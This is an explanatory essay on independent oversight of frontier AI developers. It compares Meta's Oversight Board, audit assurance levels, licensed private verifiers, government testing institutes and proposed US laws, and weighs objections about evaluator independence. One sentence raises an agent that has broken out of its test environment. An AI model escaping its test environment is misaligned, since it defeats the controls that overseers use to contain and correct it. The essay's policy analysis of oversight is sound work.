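Meta's Oversight Board is the closest precedent for an outside body funded by a technology company. Since 2020, it has taken cases on whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta pays for the Board through a trust, which protects it from losing its budget over a single unwelcome ruling. Meta must follow the Board's decisions on individual posts but only has to respond to its wider recommendations.

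The Board can hear only a tiny share of complaints. According to its annual report for 2023, it received nearly 400,000 appeals that year and issued just over 50 decisions, fewer than one for every 7,000 appeals. About 90% of those decisions overturned Meta's original decision. As with Medicare appeals, the overturn rate is a poor guide to the cases nobody reviewed, because the Board picks cases that raise difficult or important questions. Many of its decisions were also short rulings on posts where Meta had already admitted a mistake once the Board asked about it.

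The Board is also slow by the standards of social media. It can take 90 days to decide an ordinary case, although it can decide urgent ones in 48 hours to 30 days. Meta also still writes the rules. In January 2025 it loosened its hateful speech policy, and the Board could only criticise the company afterwards for acting hastily.

In autumn 2026 the Oversight Board turned to AI. In *Tying Tech to the Mast*, Board member Nossel (2026) drew on her experience there to consider what independent oversight of advanced AI has to get right. The title refers to Ulysses, who ordered his crew to tie him to the mast so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Two weeks later, the Board's *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026), an open letter to AI developers, supported independent oversight but insisted on careful design.

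The evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are weaker than the Board by the standard of Nossel's title, because Meta has given up its final say over at least some decisions and neither AI company has. An AI company could start by letting an outside panel decide one narrow question, such as whether an agent that has broken out of its test environment can be put back into use.

The Board's rulings are easier to check than METR's report, because anyone can look at a disputed post and judge whether the ruling was sensible, while readers of the report can't see most of the evidence. Mistakes are also easier to repair on Facebook, where Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed.

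### Other designs for auditing developers

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of advanced AI. An audit at the lowest level examines particular systems for a limited time and relies partly on what the company provides. The highest level requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Publishing an audit's level would help readers interpret a clean report, because finding no problems in a six-week visit means less than finding none after a year of unrestricted access. It would also discourage companies from presenting a brief review as a full audit.

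Under another proposal, the government licenses private verifiers and requires developers to hire one. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out a version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government decides what results it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and the verifiers compete to find good ways to achieve them. Competition could bring in expertise that governments lack. But if developers choose among the verifiers, lenient ones may win the most business, as happened with factory auditors in Gujarat. To prevent this, the government would need to test the verifiers' work and withdraw licences from lenient ones, or assign verifiers itself.

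Governments can also test AI models. In the UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), a minister confirms that Britain's AI Security Institute still tests the most capable models before release. A public institute does not depend on developers for income, but in Britain it does depend on their cooperation, so it may miss the models that most need testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British institute for testing.

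*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes laws that would make several of these checks compulsory in the United States. Leading developers would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators. The government could block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei does not want a general pause in AI development.

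The power to block training is the biggest change from current practice. Robodebt continued for years partly because the bodies that examined it could only recommend changes, and METR is in the same position today. Under Amodei's plan, an evaluator who found a serious danger could report it to an authority able to act.

It is uncertain whether Congress will pass anything like this. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that AI legislation had largely stalled under the Republicans. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and want a bill, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation.

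### Objections and replies

Some critics doubt that evaluators can be independent of the companies that admit them. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties. Anthropic can also take away any authority METR has.

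METR relies on donations, so it does not need Anthropic's fees, and it has a conflict-of-interest policy. It has also contradicted the company in public. But it needs Anthropic to grant it access, and an evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report has a reason to soften its findings. A law requiring developers to give evaluators access would reduce that pressure, especially if someone other than the developer chose the evaluators.

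Secrecy is a harder problem because some of the information could help a rival or an attacker, but it does not always prevent outside evaluation. For a pilot in early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, none of the companies' redactions hid anything important to its conclusions. Where secrets matter, a company could show them in confidence to a second evaluator, a regulator or a parliamentary committee. Anthropic has so far refused Byrne, even though confidential disclosure and publication carry quite different risks.

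There are also too few qualified evaluators. METR is working at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a gap in its methods could cause it to miss the same fault at both companies. Apollo and Transluce are also at OpenAI, which may help if the three don't all use the same tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says access is not enough without expertise and tests that others can repeat, EconoTimes reports.

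Developers may worry more about delay. The DeepMind review took about four months of one person's working time for a single round of comments, with no reply from the company. At one day a week, the work was spread over three months. Six people working full time could have finished it in about three weeks, within the waiting period Amodei proposes. Evaluators who already work inside the company can start earlier, during training.

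The charge of "regulatory capture" is that a business shapes regulation to suit itself, for instance by supporting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this accusation against Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the September essay for a different reason. He agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but he does not think the company winning it and preparing to go public should set the pace for everyone.

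Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn this charge before. In his defence, a power to block risky training would fall first on the few companies that train the strongest models, including his own. But a slowdown could also preserve the leading company's advantage, and a large company can more easily bear the cost of hosting evaluators. Lawmakers could address both concerns by applying the heaviest duties only to the most capable models and giving Anthropic no role in choosing its evaluators. Karpf's objection supports relying on laws rather than voluntary promises, as the November essay also proposes.

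### The evidence on results so far

Outside review has changed what companies write. METR (2026) examined a section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the danger of AI automating research. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of the company's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Anthropic then planned changes, which METR expected to appear in the public report. The planned changes improve the report's argument, but they do not show that anyone used the model more safely.

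The test of Anthropic's monitoring came closer to a practical benefit, because the company can fix weaknesses it knows about. It is too early to judge the OpenAI programme, because Transluce's six weeks have only just begun and Apollo's four months run into 2027.

No published study has measured whether embedded evaluators prevent incidents, and there is no comparison group like the one in Gujarat. There is also no documented case of their findings stopping a release. In November 2026, a British MP mentioned a decision by Anthropic to pause its next model in a question to a minister, but neither the MP nor the minister linked the decision to an evaluator.

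Companies could make the effect of outside evaluators easier to see. Before reading an evaluator's report, managers could record whether they intend to release the model and under what safeguards, then publish what they changed afterwards. They could also plant known faults in some of the records they hand over and count how many the evaluators find.
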